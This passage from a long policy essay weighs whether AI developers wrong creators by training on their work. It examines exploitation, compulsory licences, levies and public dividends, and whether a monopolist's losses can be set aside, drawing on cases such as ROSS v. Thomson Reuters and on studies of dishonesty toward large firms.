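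That gap is a reason to make developers disclose what they trained on and deal with complaints like Rutkowski's, but it is hard to derive a right to forbid training from it. A camera can't be held responsible for its pictures either, and we hold photographers responsible instead of giving everyone a veto over cameras. Bozenhard acknowledges that it is unclear what concrete property right would follow from the idea.

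### Exploitation

One person can exploit another without taking anything the other owns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them, or using their vulnerability for one's own benefit. For example, a seller might charge a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker agrees to the price and is better off than with no sale, but much worse off than after a fair one. Exploitation can therefore occur even when the exploited person consents and benefits. On most accounts, though, the exploiter must gain unfairly.

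Developers gain from training, since even one that loses money overall gets a model. It is harder to say what would make that gain unfair, because getting something for nothing isn't enough. An earlier version of the encyclopedia's entry gives Joel Feinberg's example of a driver who gets through thick fog by following the taillights of the car in front. The driver benefits from the other's efforts without asking or paying, but does the other no harm. Feinberg called this harmless parasitism, and a developer that trains on the hobbyist's answer may be doing much the same.

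Training would be exploitative if creators helped make something valuable and got less than a fair share of it because they were in no position to bargain. One test of a fair share, from economics, is how much value a person's contribution adds. Let V(N) be the value of a model that learns from all N creators. The hobbyist adds V(N) − V(N−1), which is practically zero, because plenty of other people have explained capacitors. By this test, paying the hobbyist nothing is about right, and the same is true of almost every other creator. But if all of them withheld their work at once, the developer would lose V(N) − V(0), most of the model's value. The developer can therefore pass the test with each creator separately while paying nothing for the combined work it depends on.

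Workers in this position can form a union and bargain together. People who write forum posts are too scattered to do this easily, and many of them learned about training only after developers had copied their posts. If developers pay nothing only because creators can't hold out for more, they seem to be taking advantage of a vulnerability. Consent wouldn't necessarily fix this, because an artist who agrees to training because they can't afford to leave Instagram is in some ways like the hiker who agrees to pay $1,000.

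Still, a fair share for the hobbyist might be tiny, and the free use of a chatbot may already be worth more. The charge of exploitation is more convincing for an illustrator whose clients have switched to an image generator trained partly on the illustrator's pictures. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) accuses big AI firms of exploitation because their models imitate the style and voice that creators earn their living from. But the illustrator might have lost just as many clients to a generator trained only on other people's pictures, so the lost income alone can't show exploitation. The unfairness has to come from how the developer used the illustrator's own work.

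*The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) points out that AI developers aren't the first to extract value from people who get little or nothing in return, but that imitation makes the connection to the original workers clearer. Any unfairness is therefore easier to notice, though not necessarily greater.

Craig (2025), in *The AI Copyright Trap*, warns against inferring that if something is valuable, someone must have a property right in it. A car's taillights help the driver behind, for example, but the driver in front can't charge for that benefit. The argument from exploitation doesn't need this inference because it concerns how people divide a gain, not who owns what. For the same reason, it is a stronger argument for paying creators than for letting them veto training. Gordon Tapiero and Kaplan (2025) propose using the law of unjust enrichment to give creators moderate compensation but no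 power to stop training.

### What follows for a small non-profit

Suppose a small non-profit trains a model on the hobbyist's answer and gives the model away. If training takes the hobbyist's property, the non-profit has taken it too, whatever its purpose. The good cause might count in the non-profit's favour, but it would count equally for a large company that gave its model away.

Goetze's further objections do depend on who the developer is. Image generators take opportunities from artists, many of whom already earn little, while the benefits go to companies such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Goetze compares this to colonial conquest, in which a powerful group seizes a resource, declares a right to it and keeps the profits. These objections have less force against a non-profit, although a free image generator might take just as many commissions from artists. They are also separate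 from the complaint about labour, since Goetze thinks the unfair distribution would persist even if developers paid royalties.

A non-profit has to respect a site's refusal just as Google does. In the same way, a gallery's ban on photography applies to students as well as film crews, unless the gallery chooses to exempt students.

Bozenhard's argument applies equally to non-profits and large companies, because no model can answer for what it borrows. If it is enough for the developer to answer for it, a non-profit that publishes its data and methods is in a better position than a company that keeps them secret. But a large company could publish them too.

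The non-profit can best defend itself against the charge of exploitation, since it may gain little and the hobbyist can use the model for free. This defence depends on what the non-profit does with the model. Being small would not be enough, because a start-up with three employees that sells a chatbot and pays creators nothing takes the same kind of advantage of them as a large company would. The defence is incomplete, because another company may be able to download the free model and build a paid product on it.

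So anyone who objects to Google training on the hobbyist's answer because nobody asked the hobbyist should also object when the non-profit does it. If they object only to Google, their real objection is probably about profit, competition or power.

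## The view that developers may use the work but must pay

Someone who thinks developers exploit the radio hobbyist may want the hobbyist to get a share of the money but not a veto. The law could do this by letting developers train on the hobbyist's answer without asking, as long as they pay for it.

### A right to refuse or a right to payment

The legal distinction comes from Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). Under a property rule, anyone who wants what you own has to buy it at a price you accept, so you can refuse. Under a liability rule, they may take it without your agreement if they pay a price that a court or public body sets. A house can fall under both rules. A neighbour can buy it only if you agree to sell, but the government can take it to build a road and pay you what it judges the house to be worth.

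Calabresi and Melamed illustrate the case for a liability rule with a town of 100,000 people that wants to turn some land into a park. Each resident would pay $100, so the park is worth $10 million to the town. The land has 1,000 owners, who each value their parcel at $8,000, or $8 million in all. Everyone could gain from a sale. But each owner has a reason to hold out for more of the $2 million difference, and if enough of them do, there will be no park. A public body could solve this by valuing the parcels and making the owners sell at that price.

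The drawback is that the official price may be too low. If a property owner says they wouldn't sell for less than $12,000, the public body can't easily tell whether they are bluffing or really value the property that much.

Many people find a liability rule attractive for training data because the data has so many owners. In *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), a committee of India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) considered separate licences impractical, partly because the internet's content may belong to a billion copyright owners.

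The comparison with the park is imperfect because the town needs nearly every parcel, while a developer can easily do without the hobbyist's answer. A single creator therefore gains little power by holding out. The better reason for a liability rule is the difficulty of finding and negotiating with so many people. A scheme could avoid most of this and still let the few who strongly object withdraw their work.

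### Five ways to pay

Proposals for payment differ mainly in the following ways.

| Design | Who sets the price | Who gets the money | Can a creator refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnright | Creators or their brokers, by bargaining with developers | Copyright holders who register | Yes |
| Collective licence | A society that bargains for many creators | The society's members, and sometimes non-members | Yes, by staying out or opting out |
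| Compulsory licence | A public body | Copyright holders, usually through a society | No |
| Levy | Lawmakers or a regulator | Creators, through collecting societies | Depends on the scheme |
| Public dividend | Lawmakers | Everyone | No |

Thomas Malone, a management professor at MIT, proposed the "learnright" in 2023, according to MIT Sloan. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* (Pasquale, Malone and Ting, 2025) describes it as a new exclusive right to license AI training. This is a property rule, because the copyright holder can refuse, but its supporters mainly hope that creators will sell licenses. *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era. We Need 'Learnright'* (Malone and Pasquale, 2026) suggests that brokers could negotiate for groups of creators, or that a clearinghouse could work like ASCAP, which collects fees from radio stations and venues and distributes them to songwriters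 and publishers. Auditors would check what developers had trained on, and employees who reported unlicensed use would earn rewards. Creators would have to opt in, so a hobbyist unaware of the scheme would probably get nothing. The learnright was still a proposal in July 2026.

Collective licensing already exists. Copyright Clearance Center's *AI Systems Training License* (2026) lets organisations train AI systems on content they already buy or subscribe to, and the center passes royalties to rights holders. This helps journal publishers more than people who post on free forums. Serena Dederding of the Copyright Licensing Agency told a UK Parliament committee that many creators couldn't yet reach the licensing market, and that the agency hoped to launch a training licence within a year. The Danish Expert Group on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence recommended requiring explicit consent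 for this kind of use and making collective licensing easier.

An "extended" collective licence also covers creators who never joined the society, though they can usually opt out. This brings it closer to a liability rule, since a society can license the hobbyist's answer without the hobbyist knowing. Australia's government was considering extended and compulsory licences in November 2026, according to a letter from the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), which represents organisations across the creative industries.

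India has the most detailed plan for a compulsory licence. The DPIIT committee proposes letting developers train on any copyrighted work they can lawfully access, even if the owner objects. A government-appointed committee would set the royalty as a percentage of revenue from the AI systems trained on these works, and courts could review the rate. Fox Mandal's *AI Training* (2025) adds that the rate would be reviewed every three years. If the rate were 1%, a developer with $500 million in revenue from those systems would owe $5 million, however many works it had used. A new non-profit would collect the money and pass it to copyright societies, which would pay their members and anyone else who had registered their works.

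Nasscom, which represents India's technology industry, dissented. It wanted developers to be able to train for free on lawfully accessed material unless rights holders opted out. The plan has since stalled. In July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused to stop OpenAI from using a news agency's articles, and held provisionally that the training was lawful without a licence, as Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. By October the committee had gone quiet and its second paper was months late, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

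A levy is a charge that developers owe by law. Unlike a compulsory licence fee, it doesn't have to be a payment for permission, so a government could charge it even if training were already legal. Many European countries charge similar levies on blank discs and recording devices to compensate creators for private copying. The French developer Mistral called for a European content levy in 2026, according to *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) by the European think tank Open Future. Open Future wants a collective payment tied to training because it thinks individual licensing can't cover most of the content that models learn from.

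Germany suggested a different basis for payment in a paper to the European Commission on 27 November 2026. *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output* (Mills, 2026) reports that developers would pay when their models' output competes directly with human work. Collecting societies would share the money among rights holders who allow training, and those who opt out would negotiate their own licences. Germany hasn't settled how to calculate the fee or what counts as direct competition.

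A public dividend would go to everyone, on the ground that the data came from everyone. Much of what models learn belongs to no one, so it may be arbitrary to pay only copyright holders. Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) criticises the Indian plan on similar grounds. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists several taxes that could fund a dividend, including a data tax on model makers, platforms and data brokers. It also lists public ownership.

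A US bill from September 2026 would tax AI tokens to fund housing, infrastructure and care, as Osmonbekov (2026) describes in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. The tax is a response to possible mass unemployment, not a payment for data, so the case for it would be just as good if developers had licensed every word. A data dividend funded by a US tax would probably pay only Americans, although the web's authors live all over the world.

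### Fifty cents a picture

Critics of licensing often say that the sums would be too small to matter. Carrier and Slater (2025), in *Worried About AI Monopoly?*, take the example of Stability AI, which was worth roughly $1 billion when its image generator became famous and had trained it on more than 2 billion images. If artists had received the company's entire value, with nothing for lawyers or agents, they would have got

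$1,000,000,000 ÷ 2,000,000,000 = $0.50 per image.

A one-off payment from one company, divided equally among the pictures, wouldn't support anyone who had only a few pictures in the data. Even if the company's entire value were paid out, an illustrator with 1,000 pictures would get only $500, and a real scheme would take only a small part of that value.

But creators could receive payments every year and from many developers. If developers together earned $100 billion a year and paid 2% of it into a fund, the fund would receive $2 billion a year, or $1 for each of the 2 billion images, and the illustrator would get $1,000 a year. Adding yearly payments from Stability AI to the original 50 cents would double-count its profits, because a company's valuation already includes the profits that investors expect it to make later.

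The fund could also pay more for some works than for others. If half of Stability AI's $1 billion went to the most valuable 1% of the images, each of those 20 million images would earn $25, and the rest would earn about 25 cents each. An illustrator with 1,000 images in the top group would get $25,000. But someone would have to decide which images belong in that group, and the DPIIT committee cites scholars who think it would be very hard to measure how much each work contributes to a model's output. A cruder rule might set rates by type of work, with a higher rate for novels than for forum comments, but a bad novel would then earn more than an excellent comment.

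Creators could also bargain as a group, which would give them leverage that each lacks alone. In Carrier and Slater's example, this couldn't have raised the payment above 50 cents, because the example already gives artists the whole company. But it could affect whether they got 5 cents or nothing, and it might also win them terms other than money, such as credit or a ban on imitating living artists by name.

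If the hobbyist's fair share is 50 cents, paying it is fairer than paying nothing. But spending $2 to find the hobbyist and send them that 50 cents is hard to defend, especially if the money could go to a fund for repair forums instead.

### Paying someone who would have refused

Many creators don't want to sell at any price. The Copyright Alliance (2026), in its response to the Indian plan, objects that compulsory licences take away the owner's right to decide who uses a work and on what terms, and that they treat all works as equally valuable. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in July 2026 that artists should control both the use of their work and its price, and that "anything less, is theft". The Digital Creators Coalition quoted this back to him when his government began considering compulsory licences.

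If the wrong is ignoring someone's wishes, payment doesn't remove it. If you take your neighbour's rowing boat without permission, leaving $20 on the seat doesn't make it acceptable. The neighbour may even find the money insulting, since it suggests they objected only to the price.

We accept forced sales in some cases, such as when a city needs land for a road, because the road usually can't go round every house. But a developer can leave any one novel out of a model's training data, so it is hard to see why the law should force the novelist to sell. The German plan seems better than the Indian one in this respect, because it pays those who stay in and lets others opt out. An objector would still need a right to refuse, and the arguments from labour and control over copying don't clearly show that most creators have one.

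The DPIIT committee rejects opt-outs because small creators often don't know about them and can't check whether developers comply. It also worries that many opt-outs would make the data less representative. The objection about small creators is strong against a system that pays nothing to creators who don't opt out. It is weaker if those creators are paid, although the committee's own plan would pay only those who register.

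The Copyright Alliance also argues that payment doesn't require compulsion, because a voluntary market is growing. It had tracked more than 200 licences that copyright owners had granted or offered for AI over two years. One licence can cover many works, so the number of works involved may be much larger. But the copyright owners it names are mostly companies such as Disney, Universal Music and The New York Times, so the deals don't show that a voluntary market would reach hobbyists.

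The alliance bases its legal objection on the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. Under the convention, countries may allow copying without permission only in special cases that don't conflict with the normal ways of making money from a work or unreasonably harm the author's interests. The alliance thinks a licence that covers nearly every work and every developer can't be a special case and would undercut the licences owners already sell.

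### Who would get the money

People who want training to be free of charge doubt that payments would help the creators who need them. Carrier and Slater point out that Universal Music Group owns the publishing rights to over 5 million songs and that Getty claims to have 625 million items. At 50 cents an item, Getty would collect about $312 million before paying any photographers, while an illustrator with 1,000 pictures would get $500. Scaria, an Indian law professor, expects that only big music labels and publishers would gain much from the DPIIT plan.

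Licensing fees paid to a publisher may also not reach the author. A University of Amsterdam paper argues this about licensing in the European Union, where the fees go to whoever holds the rights, according to Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*. The paper considers levies and residual rights as remedies. A residual right would let authors keep a claim to payment after selling the copyright.

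This objection applies mainly to particular ways of dividing the money. A scheme could cap what any one company receives, or pay authors directly. The objection is still serious, because large rights holders have more influence than hobbyists over how lawmakers design these schemes.

Scaria's deeper objection is that developers need no licence if training does not infringe copyright. A radio station pays for a compulsory licence because playing a song without one would infringe copyright. Charging developers for training that does not infringe would give copyright holders money for something they never had a right to control.

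Scaria accepts that a government may still tax AI developers, but thinks it should call this a tax and share the proceeds with everyone. The objection therefore doesn't rule out a public dividend, since taxing a company doesn't require showing that it took anyone's property. A dividend might even suit the hobbyist better. If the $2 billion a year from the earlier example were divided equally among the 3.15 billion web pages in Olmo 3's final mix, each page would earn its author about 63 cents. If it were divided equally among 340 million Americans, each would get about $6. The dividend would therefore pay an American hobbyist more unless they had written about ten or more of those pages, and they wouldn't have to register any of them.

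## The view that a monopolist's interests may be set aside

Licences and levies would cost developers money, so developers have a reason to object to them. Someone who thinks a developer is a monopolist may reply that this cost doesn't matter.

Written out in full, the argument from monopoly might run like this:

1. The developer has a monopoly.
2. When we decide what rules a firm must follow, a monopolist's losses count for nothing.
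3. So the developer's losses are no reason against making it pay for licences.
4. Creators would gain from those licences.
5. Nobody else would lose more than creators gain.
6. So the developer should have to pay for licences.

Step 1 is a factual claim about markets. Step 2 is the moral claim, and it needs a defence because people don't usually lose their moral claims by holding a particular position in a market. Someone might defend it by saying that the monopolist didn't earn its profits, that nobody can fully own what everyone else depends on, that the firm gained its position by wronging others, or that powerful firms can look after themselves. The philosopher Robert Nozick developed the point about ownership, though he wasn't attacking monopolies. The other three defences are reconstructed from common ideas about desert, wrongdoing and fairness, not taken from particular authors.

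### A licence that costs $100 million

Suppose a new rule makes a dominant developer license its training data, at a cost of $100 million a year. Creators receive $60 million of this, and the other $40 million goes to lawyers, auditors and record-keeping.

If w is the weight we give the developer's loss, the rule's net benefit is 60 − 100w million dollars, so the rule does more good than harm when w is below 0.6. At full weight, the rule produces a net loss of $40 million. At half weight it produces a net gain of $10 million, and if we set the loss aside, the gain is $60 million.

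Failing the test at full weight counts less against the rule than it seems to. The $60 million that moves from the developer to creators cancels out, leaving only the overheads, so any transfer with overheads would fail. That suggests the test leaves something out. An extra $1,000 probably matters more to an illustrator who is losing commissions than to the shareholders of a large company. If we count creators' dollars double, their gain counts as $120 million, and the rule passes even with the developer's loss at full weight. Creators may also have a claim to the money because the developer took unfair advantage of them. Neither reason for favoring creators depends on the developer being a monopolist.

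Setting the developer's loss aside has stranger results. The rule would still pass if overheads took $99 million and creators got $1 million. There would also be no reason to prefer a rule that delivered the same $1 million at a cost of $2 million, unless the wasted work counted separately.

### Who bears a firm's losses

A company has no welfare of its own, so when it loses $100 million, people bear the loss. Customers may pay more or get a worse product, staff may earn less or lose their jobs, and shareholders may get smaller returns. The shareholders include billionaire founders and people whose pension funds hold the shares.

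Suppose the developer raises its prices and its customers bear $30 million of the cost. The customers aren't monopolists, so their loss counts in full even if the developer's does not.

| Weight on the developer's own loss | Developer bears all $100 million | Customers bear $30 million of it |
|---|---|---|
| Full | −$40 million | −$40 million |
| Half | +$10 million | −$5 million |
| Zero | +$60 million | +$30 million |

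If we give the monopolist's interests half weight, the higher prices are enough to reverse the conclusion. If we give those interests no weight, the rule passes unless customers bear more than $60 million. Step 5 of the argument can therefore fail even if step 2 is right, so we have to find out who actually bears the cost.

Market power affects who bears the cost of a fee, but this doesn't justify setting aside a monopolist's interests. In the simplest textbook model, a monopolist already charges the price that earns it the most. A fixed annual fee doesn't change that price, so the monopolist pays the fee out of its profits. A fee for each customer raises the price, by half of the fee if demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. Firms in a competitive market have little spare profit, so in the long run they pass on nearly all of a shared cost. There is therefore good reason to worry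 less about customers when a monopolist pays a fixed fee, but not to ignore the staff or the savers.

### Profits that nobody earned

Suppose a chatbot costs $10 a month to provide, including a normal return for investors. With enough competition, the price would fall to about $10. A monopolist can charge $15 because its customers have no alternative. One might say the firm has no grounds for complaint if it loses the extra $5, since it did nothing to deserve that money. John Stuart Mill similarly argued that when land rose in value through nothing its owners had done, the state could tax the increase.

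This argument is convincing about the $5. The firm would be left with what it could have made in a competitive market, and it is hard to see why it should be entitled to more. But the argument doesn't apply to the other $10, which pays for computers, staff and capital.

In the licensing example, suppose $80 million of the developer's cost would come out of monopoly profit and $20 million out of ordinary returns. If we set aside the $80 million, the rule passes by $40 million. But if the developer has only $30 million of monopoly profit to lose, the other $70 million counts and the rule fails by $10 million. The result therefore depends on an estimate of the monopoly profit, which requires comparing the firm with one in a hypothetical competitive market. A developer that makes no profit has no monopoly profit to set aside, however many people use its models.

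Society also offers some monopoly profit on purpose, as a reward. Patents, for example, give inventors a temporary monopoly to encourage invention. A developer that charges more for a year because it has the best model could say that its profit is the same kind of reward.

The people who lose the unearned profit may not be the people who gained it, either. Suppose a nurses' pension fund pays $100 for a share that would be worth only $60 if the firm faced competition. If the law then removes the monopoly profit, the share falls to $60 and the fund loses $40, while the founder who sold it the share keeps the extra $40. It seems right that investors accept the risk of new laws, so the government probably owes the fund no compensation. But the nurses still have smaller pensions, and their loss should count when the law's benefits and harms are added up.

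### The only water hole in the desert

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, defends strong property rights but accepts a version of Locke's condition that owners leave enough for others. Someone who takes permanent ownership of an unowned thing must compensate anyone made worse off by losing the freedom to use it. So nobody may take the only water hole in a desert, or buy up all the water holes one at a time, and then charge whatever they like. The same limit applies to someone who owned one water hole among many if all the others dry up, even through no fault of the owner.

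According to Nozick, the right to own something never extended to charging the thirsty travellers, so there is no right for their thirst to override. He says an overridden right leaves a moral trace, and here there is none. Of the four defences, this one comes closest to setting an interest aside. If the owner complains about the fortune they could have made from dying travellers, we don't weigh it against the travellers' lives, because the owner never had a claim to it.

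But Nozick doesn't apply this to everyone who controls something vital. In one of his examples, a medical researcher makes a new drug from ordinary chemicals and will sell it only on their own terms. Patients may need the drug badly and have no other supplier, but the researcher hasn't made them worse off by taking the chemicals, because anyone else can still get them. Nozick compares the researcher to the only surgeon who can perform some operation. The surgeon eats food to stay alive and work, and nobody thinks this gives patients a claim on the surgeon's services.

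An AI model looks more like the drug than the water hole. Copying the hobbyist's answer doesn't remove it from the forum, and rival developers can get the same page from Common Crawl. Nozick also explicitly excludes the harm a seller suffers when someone acquires materials, makes the same kind of product and competes, so the business writers lose to the model wouldn't count.

The comparison with the water hole is better if the free supply disappears. Suppose a developer copied the repair forum, the forum later closed, and nobody else kept a copy. The developer would then have the only remaining copy of something that had been open to everyone. Nozick adds that the case would be different if the owner's water hole had survived because of special precautions the owner took, so the developer might reply that it saved the text from being lost. That reply would be much weaker if the forum had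 closed because its members had moved to the developer's chatbot, since the developer would have helped to cause the loss.

Even so, Nozick's theory gives critics of AI developers little practical help. He measures harm against a very low baseline, roughly how people would live without private property, and he thinks a free market will never push anyone below it. As someone buys up a scarce resource, the price of what remains rises, so buying all of it becomes harder. Almost anyone who can use an overpriced chatbot is well above that baseline. A critic could instead compare how customers fare now with how they would fare in a competitive market, and many people would find that more reasonable, but the critic would then need a different theory of property.

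The limit also removes fewer of the owner's rights than the argument from monopoly requires. The owner of the water hole can't charge whatever they like or turn thirsty people away, but the owner may still drink from it and keep their other property. For a developer, the equivalent would be a price cap or a duty to give people access to the model. This might matter when others want to copy from the developer. It doesn't show that the developer should pay the hobbyist, because the limit concerns what owners owe to people who need their property, and the hobbyist may not need the model.

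### Gains from wrongdoing

Some firms dominate a market because they cheated, for example by making secret deals to keep rivals out or by building their first product from stolen material. It seems perverse to let such a firm object that a new rule would reduce the profits it gained by cheating.

The law has a similar principle. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), New York's highest court refused to let a man inherit from the grandfather he had murdered, even though the will named him. The court didn't weigh his disappointment against the interests of the other heirs. But he lost only the inheritance, and his crime didn't entitle strangers to take property he already owned.

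If we apply this to a developer, what it forfeits should depend on what it did. A developer that saved $20 million in licence fees by pirating novels can't reasonably complain about having to pay the novelists that amount, and perhaps a penalty. The radio hobbyist isn't one of the novelists, so it is less clear that the developer owes the hobbyist anything for the piracy. If the developer had instead overcharged its advertising customers, creators would have no special claim to the proceeds.

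Forfeiture also depends little on monopoly. A start-up with three employees that pirates the same novels does the same thing to their authors as a dominant company would. And a company can become dominant without wronging anybody. US antitrust law doesn't forbid a monopoly that a firm wins by making a better product, and most people would agree that such a firm has done nothing wrong.

The argument from monopoly is circular if, as a critic might say, the wrong is the unauthorised training itself. We would have to know that training without consent wrongs creators before we could set aside the developer's objections to a rule against it, and if we already knew that, we would hardly need the argument.

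### Protecting people who can't protect themselves

A large developer can hire lobbyists, pay for economic studies and appeal against rulings it dislikes, while a hobbyist can't do any of this and may not know there is a decision to influence. Officials who rely on what they are told will therefore hear far more about the developer's losses than the hobbyist's. Giving extra weight to the interests of people who aren't heard might correct for this.

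Discounting a developer's claims seems right as a way to handle biased evidence. Suppose the developer says a rule would delay its next model at a cost of $200 million, and officials know that similar firms have usually claimed about twice the true cost. The officials should count $100 million. They would be discounting the firm's estimate while still giving its interest full weight. If an independent auditor confirmed the $200 million, they would no longer have a reason to discount it.

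A stronger view is that a powerful party's losses matter less even when everyone agrees how large they are. Derek Parfit's priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off the person who gets it, would support this in many cases. But the weight depends on how well a person's life is going, so an underpaid contractor at a monopolist would get more weight than a best-selling novelist, and nobody's weight ever falls to zero. Nor does a loss shrink because the victim can defend themselves well, just as a householder with an expensive lawyer has as much reason to complain about a burglary as one without.

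The power to influence officials is also different from market power. Airlines can compete fiercely for passengers and still employ lobbyists. If that influence is the problem, the remedy should apply to every large company that has it, including those that own copyrights.

### Where the argument would stop

Market power comes in degrees, but step 2 of the argument requires a cutoff between monopolists and other firms. Suppose we call a firm a monopolist if it can raise its prices by 10% without losing many customers. One developer can raise them by 9% and another by 11%, and a licensing rule would cost each of them $100 million. We would then count the first developer's loss in full and ignore the second's, which is hard to justify when the firms are so similar.

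A sliding scale would avoid the jump. The weight on a firm's losses would fall gradually from 1 as its market power grew, and would reach zero only if its customers had no alternative. But that is a way of discounting firms' interests, and very few firms would have theirs set aside. There is also no obvious way to decide how much market power corresponds to a weight of 0.6, the point at which the rule in the example starts to pass. Many large companies also operate in several markets, and may dominate web search while facing several strong rivals in chatbots.

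The argument would apply to some copyright owners too. Techdirt's *If Creators Suing AI Companies Over Copyright Win* describes copyright itself as a monopoly right that has always served record labels, studios and publishers better than artists. But owning the copyright in one song does not by itself give market power, because the song competes with millions of others. A catalogue of several million songs may be different, since a streaming service can hardly do without it. If Universal Music has market power for this reason, anyone who accepts step 2 has to set aside its losses when a developer trains on its catalogue without paying. The same would go for a platform that controls a large archive of posts with no good substitute.

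The natural reply is that songwriters depend on Universal for royalties. But customers, staff and savers also depend on the developer, and it would be inconsistent to consider the people behind one company and not the other. A defender of the argument could say that only people's interests count in themselves, not companies'. I think that is the most defensible position here, but it applies equally to a corner shop, so it is not an argument about monopoly.

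### Copyright misuse

US courts sometimes refuse to protect a copyright owner because of how the owner has treated competitors. Someone accused of infringement can raise the defence of copyright misuse if the owner has used the copyright against the public interest, usually to suppress competition. A court that accepts the defence won't enforce the copyright while the misuse continues.

ROSS, the start-up that copied Westlaw's headnotes, tried this defence against Thomson Reuters. It looked fairly promising, since Thomson Reuters owns one of the biggest legal research platforms and had refused to license Westlaw's content to ROSS because ROSS was a competitor.

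ROSS also brought antitrust claims against Thomson Reuters. One alleged tying, which means refusing to sell one product unless the customer also takes another. According to LawNext's *Federal Court Dismisses ROSS Intelligence's Remaining Antitrust Claim Against Thomson Reuters* (2024), ROSS said that many customers would buy Westlaw's database of judgments alone, but that Thomson Reuters sold it only with its search tools. An earlier judge had let the claim go ahead based on ROSS's allegations, before the parties had gathered evidence. Bibas (2024), who took over the case, dismissed the claim because ROSS had not "backed up its allegations with enough evidence".

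Bibas's judgment of February 2025 rejects the defence of copyright misuse in one short paragraph, because ROSS hadn't shown that Thomson Reuters used its copyrights to stifle competition. Westlaw's size made no difference. Bibas wrote that the "builders" of good research tools "earn the right to be paid accordingly". ROSS's unsuccessful appeal didn't reopen the misuse question, because the certified questions that Montgomery-Reeves lists concerned only originality and fair use.

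Bibas also observed that ROSS could have written its own summaries of the freely available judgments, or paid someone to write them, without infringing copyright. Nozick makes much the same point about the medical researcher, whose chemicals are available to everyone.

Copyright misuse therefore resembles the argument from wrongdoing more than the argument from monopoly. It depends on what the owner did, which the defendant has to prove. It also has a limited effect, since the owner loses only the power to enforce certain copyrights for a time. Misuse is a defence for people who copy, so in disputes over training it would mostly help AI developers against large publishers, and a creator couldn't use it to make a dominant developer pay.

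### Whether people think it is worse to steal from a small firm

Many people seem to care less about theft when the victim is large. In an early study of this, published in 1956, the sociologist Erwin Smigel interviewed a random sample of 212 adults at home in Bloomington, Indiana. He asked what they thought of stealing from a large business, from the government and from a small business. When they had to choose which they would rather steal from, they ranked large businesses first, the government second and small businesses last.

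Respondents had to choose, so their answers don't show that they approved of any of the options. Their reasons were also mixed. Those who picked the government mostly saw it as the lesser evil, and its impersonality and power seemed to matter to them, but fear of getting caught also played a part.

In *Tolerance Of Intellectual Property Theft*, Settle, Passyn and colleagues asked members of the public how strongly they condemned several kinds of theft, including copying intellectual property. People considered it significantly more reprehensible to steal an individual's physical belongings than to steal goods from a company. The researchers were testing whether condemnation depends on the owner being directly deprived of something. The comparison between training and stealing a farmer's wheat is weak on this point, because training doesn't take the work away from its owner.

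More recent experiments have measured behaviour as well as opinions. *The Big Dishonesty* (Martuza, Sjåstad and Thorbjørnsen, 2023) found in three studies with 2,147 participants that consumers are more dishonest towards large businesses than small ones. *Essays in Moral Decisions* (Martuza, 2024) reports eight experiments on the question with 5,670 participants in total. In some, participants said what they would do in an imagined situation, and in others they had a real chance to gain by cheating. People were more willing to cheat big businesses, and did so more often. The average difference was modest, at 0.31 of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 62% of people dealing with a big business would be more dishonest than the average person dealing with a small one, where 50% would mean no difference.

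Martuza suggests that people cheat big businesses more partly because they see them as less moral and less vulnerable. These beliefs match quite closely the arguments from wrongdoing and from the ability to protect oneself, so those arguments, though reconstructed, probably describe something people really think. The evidence for this explanation comes from statistical mediation, which checks whether the beliefs vary with the cheating. It can't rule out that people decide to cheat first and think badly of the company afterwards.

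None of these studies tested market power. A very large supermarket chain can have several close rivals, while the only pharmacy in a small town has a local monopoly. If people are more willing to cheat the supermarket than the pharmacy, they are responding to size rather than market power.

It is also hard, in general, to infer what is right from what people tolerate. The participants who cheated made money from it, so they had a motive to find excuses. And moral judgments about victims can go wrong in fairly obvious ways. *A Sorrow Shared Is a Sorrow Halved* starts from the principle that, other things being equal, a crime against several people is worse than the same crime against one. It points out that people's actual judgments don't reliably follow this principle, but nobody would conclude from this that a fraudster does less wrong by finding more victims.

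The findings could still be evidence of something that matters morally. People may be responding to the fact that a $50 loss can close a market stall for the day but make no noticeable difference to a multinational. That difference would justify giving the stall's loss more weight, but not ignoring a $100 million loss to the multinational. Martuza and colleagues regard the bias as bad for the marketplace, since large businesses create a lot of jobs, output and innovation. Someone could accept that argument about consequences and still think small firms deserve more concern.

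*Careful Cheating* (Amir and colleagues, 2016) compared deceiving one person with deceiving a group. Some participants were told only the total harm, while others were told what each member of the group would lose. According to the editorial *Dishonest Behavior, from Theory to Practice*, people were more willing to cheat a group than an individual only when they saw the harm as a total. The editorial's explanation is that not knowing what each person would lose gave them an excuse. If so, people might be less ready to set aside a developer's $100 million loss if they knew how much of it would come from their own subscriptions and pensions.

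## Whether AI developers hold monopolies

The argument from monopoly works only if the developer has a monopoly. Competition authorities normally check this by deciding which products compete with one another, measuring each firm's share of that market, and assessing how easily new firms could enter and customers could switch.

### How an authority draws a market

To decide which products compete, an authority imagines one firm that controls a whole group of products and asks whether it would profit from a small price rise, usually 5%. Suppose one firm ran every chatbot and had 1,000 subscribers who each paid $20 a month and cost $8 to serve. It would make $12,000 a month. At $21 it would make $13 from each remaining subscriber, so it would have to keep at least 924 of them to increase its profit. If 100 left for a search engine that gives AI answers, its profit would fall to $11,700. The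 authority would then add search to the market and repeat the test. Most people use chatbots and search engines for free, so authorities also ask whether users would leave if the product got slightly worse, for example by showing more adverts.

Which products a court counts as part of a market can decide a monopoly case. In 1956 the US Supreme Court cleared the chemical company DuPont of monopolising cellophane. DuPont made almost 75% of the cellophane sold in the United States, but the court also counted foil, waxed paper and other wrapping, which brought its share below 20%. Economists have criticised the decision because a monopolist raises its price until customers start to switch to other products, and at that price even poor substitutes seem to compete.

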